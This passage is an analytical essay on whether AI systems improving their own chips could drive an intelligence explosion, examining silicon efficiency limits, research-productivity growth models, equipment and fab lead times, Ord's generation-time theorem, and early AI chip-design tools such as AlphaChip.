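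Rubin can read 19.2 trillion bytes per second from its memory, according to NVIDIA. To keep its 8-bit circuits busy, it must use each byte about 900 times, compared with about 600 for its predecessor. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA had aimed for 22 trillion bytes per second but that memory suppliers struggled to reach that speed. Designers can make programs reuse data more, but some tasks, such as generating text for a single user, allow little reuse.

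Operations per joule can be a misleading measure of progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* now includes an index that also considers memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents, as measured by that index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

GPUs use about 40% of a data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Even if they used no electricity, computing per joule would rise by only about two-thirds unless the networks, other processors, cooling and other equipment also improved.

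Cooling is less of a problem for a building than for a chip. Rubin can be cooled with liquid at 45°C, which is warm enough for many sites to release the heat outdoors without refrigeration. Inside the package, up to 2,300 watts must escape through two main dies with a combined area of about 1,600 square millimetres. That is more than a watt per square millimetre, about twenty times as much as a kitchen hotplate. Stacking chips densely will be difficult unless each operation uses much less energy.

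### Making more chips instead

If chips stop improving, AI systems and robots could still build more of them. Forethought estimates that Earth has enough energy to run about 5 orders of magnitude more chips. In early 2025, AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. Their share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%, and solar power on Earth could raise the total supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

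The Earth figure is an upper limit, not a plan. Even if the 3,000-fold increase refers only to electricity, it would require power equal to about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the planet's surface. Ordinary solar panels, which are about 20% efficient, couldn't supply that much even if they covered all the land on Earth.

Some of the room for growth in AI's electricity use is also already gone. Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If they ran at full power all year, they would use nearly 1% of the world's electricity, so reaching a share of 10–30% would now take about tenfold to thirtyfold growth.

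Without any new kind of chip, computing on Earth could still grow by about 7 orders of magnitude, counting both the 2 that remain for silicon and the growth allowed by Forethought's energy ceiling. The obstacles would be land, materials, factories and construction time. Extra chips, like extra cores, would allow more or larger systems but not faster thought.

### The brain as a comparison

The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is an obvious test of what physics allows. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI hardware, and that Landauer's limit is about 6 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. It calls the comparison qualitative because an arithmetic operation involves many operations on bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also warns that such comparisons mean little unless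 people agree on what to count.

The estimate assumes that hardware performs 10¹² operations per joule. Rubin's 8-bit figure is nearly ten times higher, which reduces the brain's advantage to between 0.5 and 2.5 orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues' limit for silicon would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 8-bit precision, which is within the range for the brain. Silicon might therefore match the brain's efficiency without being replaced by another technology, but these figures are no reason to expect it to become much more efficient than the brain.

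People disagree about whether the brain is close to a physical limit. Yudkowsky has cited its inefficiency as a reason to expect machines to go far beyond it. Some critics reply that the brain is reasonably efficient for a conventional computer, and that much of the energy in any such machine goes into moving information. They conclude that an AI running on ordinary GPUs couldn't make its hardware many orders of magnitude more efficient in a few days by rewriting its own code. That seems right, but it mainly counts against a very fast explosion that depends on more efficient hardware.

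A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on food. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. If its chips are between 3 and 300 times less efficient than a brain, it does as much raw computation as 16,000 to 1.6 million brains. Even if no machine ever became more efficient than the brain, one system could still use far more computing power than any person has.

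## Whether more research still buys faster chips

Silicon chips may be able to improve another 200-fold, but engineers still have to work out how, and chip research has become much harder since the 1970s. Even so, the standard growth model implies that progress would speed up if the researchers were AIs running on the chips they were improving. The main reason to doubt this is that the model assumes chip research needs only researchers.

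### What Moore's law has cost in research

The 18-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites comes from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), treats Moore's law as steady growth of 35% a year in the number of transistors on a chip. It defines research productivity as that growth rate divided by research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, growth stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, so productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

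Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "effective researchers" by adding up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment, then dividing the total by the average income of men with university degrees. If the companies spent $10 billion in a year when that average was $100,000, that would count as 100,000 effective researchers. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, points out that this isn't a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

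The growth in research effort also depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so much of its later research may have had little to do with Moore's law. When Bloom and colleagues scaled each company's research budget by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, effort rose 8-fold instead of 18-fold.

Their series ends in 2014. Transistor counts have since grown more slowly, from 114 billion on the largest chips of 2022 to 336 billion on NVIDIA's Rubin in 2026. That is a doubling every 2.6 years, and part of the rise comes from putting more silicon into each package. The slowdown means research productivity has fallen further, unless research effort has fallen too.

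### From research effort to returns

Charles Jones, one of the four economists, had proposed a growth equation in 1995 that allows for ideas getting harder to find. Ord writes it as:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- L is the amount of research effort.
- δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
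- λ is the allowance for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much.
- β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 0, it gets no harder. If β is 0.2, each doubling of A makes the next one 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as hard.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

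For the growth rate to stay the same, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. With effort growing at about 7% a year and chips at 35%:

λ × 7% = β × 35%, so λ/β = 5

Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21.5 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of chip density.

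The result holds up fairly well when the definition of chip research changes. These returns follow from the growth rates in the working paper:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Returns (λ/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| Only research matching each company's share of chip patents | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| All research by specialist chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 4.6 |
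| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.5 |

The Intel figure is not representative of the industry. In 1971, Intel was a small company that accounted for 0.4% of chip research, so its budget grew far faster than the total.

In their *Online Appendix*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) also tried two other ways of adjusting for wages, and β stayed at 0.2. β rose to 0.3 when they measured progress by the semiconductor industry's productivity instead of transistor counts, which would put the returns at about 3.3. If transistor counts have grown by 27% a year since 2022 and research effort has kept growing at 7%, recent returns are about 4. Returns would be lower if effort has grown faster, or if progress is measured by transistor density instead of the total number of transistors in a package.

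These data determine only the ratio of λ to β. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives a β of 0.2. They chose 1 partly because there is no agreed value and partly because measuring research by spending already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1 would fit the history of Moore's law equally well.

### Researchers who run on the chips

For the past fifty years, research effort has grown because companies hired more people and bought more equipment. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, C, which their owner replaces whenever a better design is ready. If A is the computing power of each chip, the amount of research labour is:

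L = C × A

Solomonoff and Moravec used the same idea in their models. Putting it into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as chips improve if λ is greater than β, that is, if returns to research are greater than 1. In the Moore's law data they are about 5, well above 1.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses it for λ/β. Under either definition, growth accelerates when r is above 1, but the values usually differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, r is 1.8 by Ord's definition and 5 by the other.

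With those values, suppose the first doubling takes two years. It doubles the number of researchers but makes the next doubling 1.15 times as hard, so the next one takes 2 × 1.15 / 2 = 1.15 years. The one after that takes 0.66 years, and the series continues:

2 + 1.15 + 0.66 + 0.38 + … ≈ 4.7 years

Allowing for ideas getting harder to find lengthens the speed explosion from a total of 4 years to 4.7.

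If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, doubling the researchers increases progress by a factor of only 1.41, while the next doubling is 1.07 times as hard:

2 + 1.52 + 1.15 + 0.87 + … ≈ 8.3 years

Neither series could run to its end, and nor could the original speed explosion, but the early terms still matter. Silicon may have a 200-fold gain left. If that gain responded to research as density has, achieving it would take about 25 years with a fixed human workforce, taking λ as 1, and 15 years with a workforce growing at the historical rate. With AI researchers running on the chips, it would take about 4.6 years if λ is 1 and 7.3 years if λ is 0.5.

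The right value of λ depends partly on how chips improve. If better chips make each researcher think faster, λ could be close to 1, because faster thinking adds no one who might duplicate work. A low λ is more likely if better chips mostly run more copies of a program, as extra cores do.

β may also rise as silicon approaches its limits. Under the model, each doubling since 1971 has made the next one only 1.15 times as hard. If λ is 1, acceleration would continue until each doubling made the next one twice as hard. A physical limit must eventually make doublings harder than that.

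### How sceptics and believers use the same figures

Thorstad takes the 18-fold rise in effort as evidence against an explosion. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research, gives the rise much less weight. Using slightly larger figures, it argues that it is unsurprising for a doubling to take 25 times as many researchers when chips are already 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s.

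Each doubling of chip performance takes more research effort than the last, but the extra effort is small compared with the improvement in chips. Sceptics and believers in an intelligence explosion differ over which of these facts they emphasise. Which one matters depends on where the next researchers come from. A better chip doesn't produce more human engineers, so progress slows unless companies keep hiring. But if the researchers are programs, a chip that is twice as good can run twice as many of them, and the next doubling needs only 15% more researchers.

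*Draft for comment*, an essay on the same study, makes a similar distinction for the economy as a whole. According to the essay, ideas do get harder to find, but this alone does not imply stagnation.

Chips are an unusual case, however. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell by about 5.3% a year in the American economy as a whole, compared with 6.8% for chips. But β is 3.4 for the economy and only 0.2 for chips. Each doubling of the economy's productivity makes the next one almost eleven times as hard, compared with 1.15 times for chips. Chips look worse on the first measure and better on the second because they have improved so much faster than the economy. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen quickly in chips because the industry expanded its research so quickly.

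The estimated β for corn is 7.2 or 4.5, depending on which research is counted. If an AI had to improve crop yields to get more researchers, there would be no explosion. The optimistic result therefore depends on chips remaining unusually responsive to research. That result is based on decades when engineers were mostly shrinking silicon transistors, so it gives little idea of how hard a replacement for silicon would be to improve.

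### Other estimates

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also starts with returns of about 5, a figure from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The figure measures the computing power a dollar buys, so it includes cheaper manufacturing and lower energy use as well as density.

They then adjust it several times:

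1. Human thought may make up only 60% of the inputs to hardware research, so they reduce 5 to 3.
2. Better hardware runs more copies of an AI and also lets developers train a more capable one. They think this might double the returns, to 6.
3. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so they reduce 6 to 4.
4. They make a further cut, of no stated size, because some experts think current chip technology is close to its limits.

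They conclude that the returns are "comfortably above 1", but give only about a 65% chance that improvements in chip technology alone would make AI progress accelerate. They describe their note as rough. The second step is the hardest to check because it depends on how AI abilities grow, not on the history of chips. Without that step, the other adjustments would give returns of about 2 before the final cut.

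A second reason for caution applies equally to Davidson and colleagues' figure and to Bloom's. A fixed budget can keep running more AI researchers only if each dollar keeps buying more computing. Fitting more transistors on a chip isn't enough to achieve that. By the estimate that Asterisk cites, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, so a chip with twice as many transistors may cost about twice as much. The model's fixed number of chips would then need a growing budget, unless better designs got more computing out of each transistor.

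*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets λ for hardware research at 0.14, which looks far more pessimistic. The calculation multiplies 0.4, an estimate for human work on the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35, because extra money doesn't produce proportionately more research labour. The 0.4 comes from software, where the data are best, so 0.14 is not a measurement of chip research. GATE's upper value for λ is 1.

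Bloom's β of 0.2 assumes a λ of 1. If λ is 0.14, the same history of Moore's law implies a β of about 0.028, and the returns are still 5. Dividing 0.14 by the original β of 0.2 would wrongly give returns of 0.7 and no acceleration.

A low λ does make the acceleration much slower. Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them:

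| λ | β | First three doublings (years) | Time for a 200-fold gain | Total for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2, 1.15, 0.66 | 4.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2, 1.52, 1.15 | 7.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 2, 1.60, 1.28 | 8.2 years | 10 years |
| 0.14 | 0.028 | 2, 1.85, 1.71 | 12 years | 27 years |

In the last row, AI researchers reach the 200-fold gain only about three years sooner than the old trend would. That row is probably too pessimistic for AI, because copying a program avoids much of the difficulty of turning money into trained researchers. The row for 0.4 leaves that difficulty out.

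These numbers are all imprecise. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods, warns that poor data, wrongly specified models and strong correlations between inputs and outputs can make such estimates unreliable. Chip research budgets and chip performance have both risen fairly smoothly for decades, so it's hard to tell how much of the progress would have happened with less research.

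### When researchers need equipment

The larger problem is that Bloom's measure of "effective researchers" includes equipment. The returns of 5 were measured when companies bought more of everything that goes into research, whereas an AI running on faster chips increases only the amount of thinking.

Engineers can't confirm that a new way of making transistors works until somebody makes some. They run test wafers through the same kinds of machine that a factory uses, measure the results, change the process and try again. The price of a leading chip factory has risen twentyfold since the late 1990s, or roughly 11% a year before adjusting for inflation. One factory now costs around $20 billion, more than Intel's entire research budget for 2022, which *GATE* puts at $17.5 billion. Ord also notes that Moore's law has needed increasing amounts of capital as well as labour.

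Suppose that the first doubling of chip performance takes 1.2 years of thinking and 0.8 years of work on equipment, the 60:40 split that Davidson and colleagues assume. Each doubling makes both the thinking and the equipment work 1.15 times as hard for the next one. Chips that are twice as fast halve the time spent thinking, but the stock of equipment stays the same.

| Doubling | Thinking (years) | Equipment (years) | Total (years) | Total if thinking were the only input (years) |
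|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 3rd | 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 4th | 0.23 | 1.21 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 5th | 0.13 | 1.39 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 6th | 0.08 | 1.60 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 7th | 0.04 | 1.84 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| 8th | 0.02 | 2.11 | 2.1 | 0.04 |

Progress speeds up for three doublings after the first and then slows. By the eighth, each doubling takes longer than it did at the start, even though the researchers are more than a hundred times as productive. All eight together take nearly 14 years, compared with 4.6 years if thinking were the only input and 16 years on the old trend. λ and β are the same as before, so returns estimated at 5 from historical data can be consistent with no lasting acceleration.

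Davidson and colleagues use the same 60% and still get acceleration, because they treat it differently. Cutting the returns from 5 to 3 amounts to assuming that:

research = thinking^0.6 × equipment^0.4

Doubling the amount of thinking then always increases research by a factor of 1.52, however little equipment there is. A thousand times as much thinking on the same equipment would produce 63 times as much research, whereas in the table no amount of thinking can produce more than 2.5 times as much. Under their assumption, if λ is 1 and β is 0.2, growth accelerates as long as thinking accounts for more than a fifth of the inputs. The dispute is therefore more about whether thinking can keep replacing equipment as equipment becomes scarcer than about the 60%.

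Better reasoning can replace some physical experiments. Designers already test a circuit in simulation many times before anyone manufactures it, and better reasoning could pick out the most informative experiments or get more from each test wafer. Davidson and colleagues go further and call chip technology "virtual", in contrast to chip production. That description suits processor design, which NVIDIA does without owning a factory, better than the development of a new manufacturing process. To improve its process, TSMC has to run a factory, where engineers may face defects that no existing simulation predicts.

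None of the estimates above measures how well research labour can substitute for equipment in chip research. The Moore's law data can't show this either, because they combine both in a single budget. A test would need cases where research labour grew sharply while equipment did not, but the industry has normally expanded the two together.

The assumption of fixed equipment is also too strict, since a company with excellent AI researchers would want more machines for them. If its stock of equipment grew by 7% a year, the historical growth rate of chip research effort, the eight doublings in the table would take about 10 years. Doubling times would fall to just over one year and then gradually return to two years. If physics allowed it, chips would end up almost a hundred times as good as the old trend would have made them by the same date, but that lead would take decades to build.

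Someone would also have to pay for the machines. In the most sceptical of Yudkowsky's scenarios, the "intelligence fizzle", Moore's law breaks down partly because faster chips no longer accomplish much more than slower ones, so Intel has too little reason to build new factories. Spending could instead rise sharply if AI researchers were valuable enough to justify it. Even then, for each doubling to take less time than the last, equipment would have to accumulate faster and faster, and suppliers would have to build each machine before anyone could use it for research.

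## How quickly one generation of hardware can follow another

Even a company with unlimited money has to wait while suppliers build its equipment and a factory turns designs into chips. An AI system gains no speed from a better chip design until it is running on chips made to that design. The growth equations used so far leave out this delay by treating improvement as continuous, as if every small advance in chip design immediately made the designers slightly faster.

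Ord argues that this delay, the generation time, largely determines how explosive growth can be. He takes the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

### Growth in steps

Suppose that a system's ability starts at 1 and that its yearly rate of improvement equals the square of its ability. If improvement is continuous (dA/dt = A²), ability reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose that the system improves only once a year, each time by the square of its current ability. Over five years, its ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than exponential, but ability remains finite at every date.

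Larger gains wouldn't change this. If each generation takes a fixed time, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. To reach infinity by a fixed date, a system has to go through infinitely many generations before then.

Ord's theorem gives the exact requirements. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Ability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

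- **Zeno condition:** T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
- **Boundlessness condition:** ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows past every finite level.

If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so ability is still finite then. If the boundlessness condition fails, ability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If both hold, the generation times have a finite total, and every generation finishes before the date set by that total. Since some generation passes any given level of ability, ability passes every level before that date.

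Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for narrowly failing the other. Ord shows this with two extreme cases. In one, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies ability, A, by 2 to the power A. The other is his earlier example of shrinking gains, in which the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. Ability never becomes infinite in the first case, because the generation times shrink slightly too slowly, but it does in the second, despite the tiny gains.

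If ability starts at 1, the system with enormous gains reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, all in less than two years. The system with tiny gains needs about 63 years to reach 100. After a century it is at about 517, and it goes to infinity seven months later. Anyone worried about machines a hundred times as capable as people has far more reason to worry about the system with enormous gains, even though it never reaches infinity. The theorem is a strong objection to the unbounded reading of the intelligence explosion argument, but it barely affects the far-enough reading.

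### Moravec's threshold

Moravec had already looked for the borderline between growth that reaches infinity and growth that doesn't. As Ord explains, Moravec found that chips needn't keep doubling in speed for a speed explosion to occur. Suppose that the first generation takes two years, and that later generations take less time in proportion to the speed of the machines doing the work. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the times are:

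2 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 0.4 + …

This sum has no finite total. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the times are:

2 + 0.5 + 0.22 + 0.125 + 0.08 + … ≈ 3.3 years

The threshold lies between n and n², much closer to n. A speed-up of n × log n × log(log n) × …, where each factor is the logarithm of the one before, is slightly too small no matter how many factors it includes. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes it large enough.

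Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found this pattern by experimenting with continuous equations. He first tried dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), in which x reaches infinity at time n. Even with an exponent of 1.01, x still reaches infinity, at time 100. He then tried dx/dt = x(1 + log x), in which x grows as a double exponential and never reaches infinity. If the bracket is squared, x reaches infinity at time 1. Each further logarithm he added made x grow faster, but x still never reached infinity.

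The speed explosion can therefore happen even if hardware improves far more slowly than Moore's law, but it requires the whole process of designing, making and installing a new generation to keep speeding up along with the designers. If even one step always takes a week, the Zeno condition fails.

### When generations stop getting shorter

If generation times stop falling at some minimum, as Ord expects, the growth that follows depends on what each generation adds. A fixed amount per generation gives growth in a straight line, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. He finds the second quite plausible, and describes an explosion in four phases:

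0. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at the human rate.
1. AI systems do more and more of the work, which shortens each generation. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. AI systems do all the work, and generation times stop falling. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
3. Ability approaches one of the ceilings that Ord lists, and growth levels off.

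During phase 1, an observer could easily mistake the rising growth rate for the approach to infinity. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but would still be finite at every later date.

Forethought estimated that energy efficiency could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or about 22 doublings, before reaching Landauer's limit. This estimate can be used to show how much a minimum matters. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years, close to the historical rate, and that each doubling of efficiency also doubles how fast the designers work. The table also gives times for eight doublings, slightly more than the 200-fold gain estimated for silicon.

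| Shortest possible time for a doubling | Time for 8 doublings | Time for 22 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |
| 3 months | 4.75 years | 8.25 years |
| 6 months | 6 years | 13 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 23 years |
| 2 years (no acceleration) | 16 years | 44 years |

With no minimum doubling time, the twenty-second doubling takes about 30 seconds, including the time to manufacture the chips. With a three-month minimum, the growth rate rises for the first three and a half years and then stays at sixteenfold a year, which is still very fast. Even a one-year minimum nearly halves the time that 22 doublings would take without acceleration. A delay of this size would refute predictions that hardware will improve a millionfold in a few months, but not Chalmers's premise, because his "soon after" means within decades.

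The example uses efficiency as a stand-in for designer speed, which is a large simplification. A chip that does twice as much work per joule may let its owner run a second copy of a program without making either copy run faster. If most of the gain goes into copies, generation times will fall more slowly than in the table. The example also assumes that doublings never get harder and that engineers can use all the room for improvement Forethought found. Both assumptions favor the explosion argument.

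The table may be too pessimistic in one respect, though, because it gives each generation exactly one doubling. Ord warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. A loop that takes two seconds and quadruples ability has the same doubling time as a loop that takes one second and doubles it. By the last row of doublings in the example, the designers think about two million times as fast as at the start, so a three-month wait for new chips would seem to them like half a million years. They would probably use that time to plan a larger gain than a doubling. If every generation took a year but brought a fourfold gain, the 22 doublings would take 11 years, and with a sixteenfold gain they would take less than six.

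A minimum generation time therefore limits how many attempts designers get. The pace of progress then depends on how much they can achieve with each attempt, which depends mainly on how well they can predict the behaviour of hardware that nobody has built.

### How long each step takes now

According to Ord, feedback loops in AI range in length from seconds, for an AI rewriting its scaffold (the software that organizes a model's work), to decades, for designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. He adds that the shortest loops involve only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changed. The same pattern appears within hardware.

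The quickest way to produce a new generation of hardware is to design a new chip for an existing factory and manufacturing process. Engineers choose the architecture, describe the circuits in code, verify them in simulation and lay out the transistors and wires. TSMC, quoted by the industry website SemiWiki, says it now works with customers at least two to three years in advance. That period includes planning factory capacity, so it is only a rough guide to how long design takes.

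Manufacturing comes next. ALKU's *10 Semiconductor Manufacturing Process Steps to Enhance Business Efficiency* gives an average of 12 weeks to make a wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging, testing and delivery can bring the total to 26 weeks. ALKU is a staffing firm, not a manufacturer, so these figures are approximate. They suggest that even if design took no time, the first chips of a new generation could take up to six months to arrive. If those chips had a serious flaw, the designers might have to wait for another batch.

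A new factory takes longer. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei (2026), told analysts in April that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to full production. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory by then, but didn't expect volume production there until the second half of 2027, more than a year later.

Some projects move faster. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that in October 2026 TSMC announced another factory in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years, but TSMC already has a cluster of factories there, and preparation may have begun before the announcement. Semiconductor Digest cites an industry forecast of 18 new factory projects starting in 2025, most of them due to begin operating in 2026 or 2027.

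Starting without that experience is much slower. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects Terafab, the huge chip complex Elon Musk plans to build in Texas, to take five to ten years to materialize.

A new manufacturing process takes even longer. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a technology such as A14, building capacity for it and increasing production now takes five to seven years. TSMC plans to start trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028. A14 chips should use 25–30% less power than N2 chips at the same speed. N2, A14's predecessor, entered volume production in late 2025.

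Using 25–30% less energy for the same work means doing 33–43% more work per joule. With one such step about every three years, new manufacturing processes alone would take roughly six to seven years to double efficiency. AI chips have recently doubled their efficiency in about two years, so much of the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as better designs and lower-precision arithmetic. Those improvements belong to the shorter loop. But designers can't keep making large gains on an unchanged process, because the gains from specialization run out.

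TSMC can introduce processes three years apart, even though each takes five to seven years to develop, because its teams work on several at once. This overlap shortens the wait between products but not the feedback loop. If A14 reaches volume production in 2028, work on it began roughly between 2021 and 2023, when the engineers were using computers built with much older processes. Chips made with N2 arrived too late to help with most of that work. Ord models a similar delay with an equation in which today's rate of progress depends on ability a fixed time earlier. Such growth can be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

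Lithography is the slowest of these loops. EUV took more than thirty years to go from the first images to mass production, but the industry could manage without it for much of that time, so thirty years is a poor estimate of the minimum. The later upgrade to a version of EUV that prints finer details is a more useful comparison. In 2016, partly to develop this version, ASML bought a stake in the optics company that supplies its mirrors. It shipped the first machine at the end of 2023, seven years later, even though the light source and the basic method already worked at the start.

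### Which delays faster thinkers could remove

The times above include thinking, waiting and physical work. Choosing an architecture, writing the circuits and verifying them in simulation are mostly thinking, and AI tools already speed up parts of this work. If thinking became almost instant, a design project might shrink from years to the time its simulations take to run. The simulations would also run faster on better chips.

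According to EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, wafers spend most of their time in the factory queuing. Manufacturers accept this because idle machines are expensive. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the waiting time is the processing time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of the time that the machines are busy. Suppose, for illustration, that processing takes two weeks. If the machines are busy 90% of the time, wafers wait another 18 weeks. If the machines are busy half the time, the wait is two weeks. A developer in a hurry could shorten the wait by paying a factory to leave machines idle or to let its wafers jump the queue.

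The remaining time is harder to remove. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps that add material, etch it away or heat it, and most of them have to happen in order because each layer is built on the ones below it. Engineers can process many wafers at once, but that doesn't shorten the sequence for any one wafer. Reliability tests add more time. One standard test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to imitate years of use. An AI developer that replaced its chips every few months might skip much of this testing, since the chips wouldn't need to last for years, but it would still have to check that they worked.

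Construction is the most disputed part. Many people who expect rapid change think that a shortage of skilled labour is the main limit on technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. If they could do that, replacing a chip factory would hardly delay them. The same article describes Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and that could double in size within weeks.

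Robots might also help with ordinary factories. They could work day and night, and AI planners could coordinate thousands of suppliers better than people do. But somebody has to build the robots first, and a chip factory needs machines that are far harder to make than solar panels. ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines, so a company that finished its building in half the time might just wait longer for them.

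TSMC's experience in 2026 shows how far money and urgency can speed up chip supply with today's workforce. It had made $101 billion of capital investments over the previous three years, and in April it expected to spend close to $56 billion in 2026 alone. It was converting machines from an older process, asking suppliers to deliver early and bringing construction schedules forward. Wei still expected supply to be very tight through 2027, and repeated that there were "no shortcuts". He had a commercial reason to stress this, because analysts were asking about Terafab, a possible competitor. But TSMC also had a strong reason to build faster, because its customers wanted far more chips than it could make.

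This is good evidence that spending alone doesn't remove the delays, but much weaker evidence about AI, because no company has yet had millions of expert engineers and a large robot workforce. Ord expects self-improvement to shorten many kinds of feedback loop by a substantial factor, though some steps would still need a minimum time. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

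Biology shows that complicated physical things can multiply quickly, since fruit fly populations can double in days. Epoch AI accepts this as proof that such growth is possible, but considers it weak evidence about what AI could build. It proposes a more direct method, which is to choose a specific technology, state how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and estimate how long they would need to develop it. The only public example Epoch AI could think of was Binder's solar design. A similar study of a chip factory would have to determine, for each machine, which delays come from a shortage of engineers and which would remain even with unlimited engineers.

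## What AI has contributed to chip design so far

AI systems already help to design the chips that run AI, and Google has probably completed one cycle of the chip technology loop. An AI program laid out parts of Google's chips, Google trained language models on chips from the same line, and a system built on those models then improved a circuit for a later chip. But the quantified hardware gains are small, each equal to perhaps a month of ordinary progress, and nobody has shown that one generation's gain made the next one larger.

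### From an architecture to a layout

Designing a chip starts with its architecture. Engineers decide how many arithmetic units to include, how much memory to put near them and how data will move between them. They then describe the logic in code, usually Verilog, stating what each circuit does at every tick of the clock. During verification, they use simulation and mathematical proof to check that the code does what they intended. In physical design, software turns the code into logic gates, finds a position for each gate and routes the wires. After a last set of checks, called sign-off, the team sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

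Chip designers work within the rules of an existing manufacturing process, so an AI that excels at design might not help develop the next one.

AI is now used at every stage of chip design, usually with older software checking its output. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of more than 40 systems, describes AI agents that search for promising solutions while conventional programs check whether each one meets its targets. (EDA, or electronic design automation, is the industry's name for chip-design software.) These checks make it fairly safe to use an AI that makes mistakes.

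### AlphaChip and its critics

Physical design was the first stage at which AI seemed to beat engineers. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2020) describes a program, later named AlphaChip, that was trained at Google to decide where a chip's components should go. It mainly places macros, large ready-made blocks such as memories, whose positions largely determine how long the wires have to be. Nobody could try every arrangement, since a thousand items can fill a thousand positions in about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways.

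AlphaChip divides the chip's surface into a grid and places one macro at a time, as *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) explains. At the end, the program gets a score:

score = −(wire length + a × congestion + b × density)

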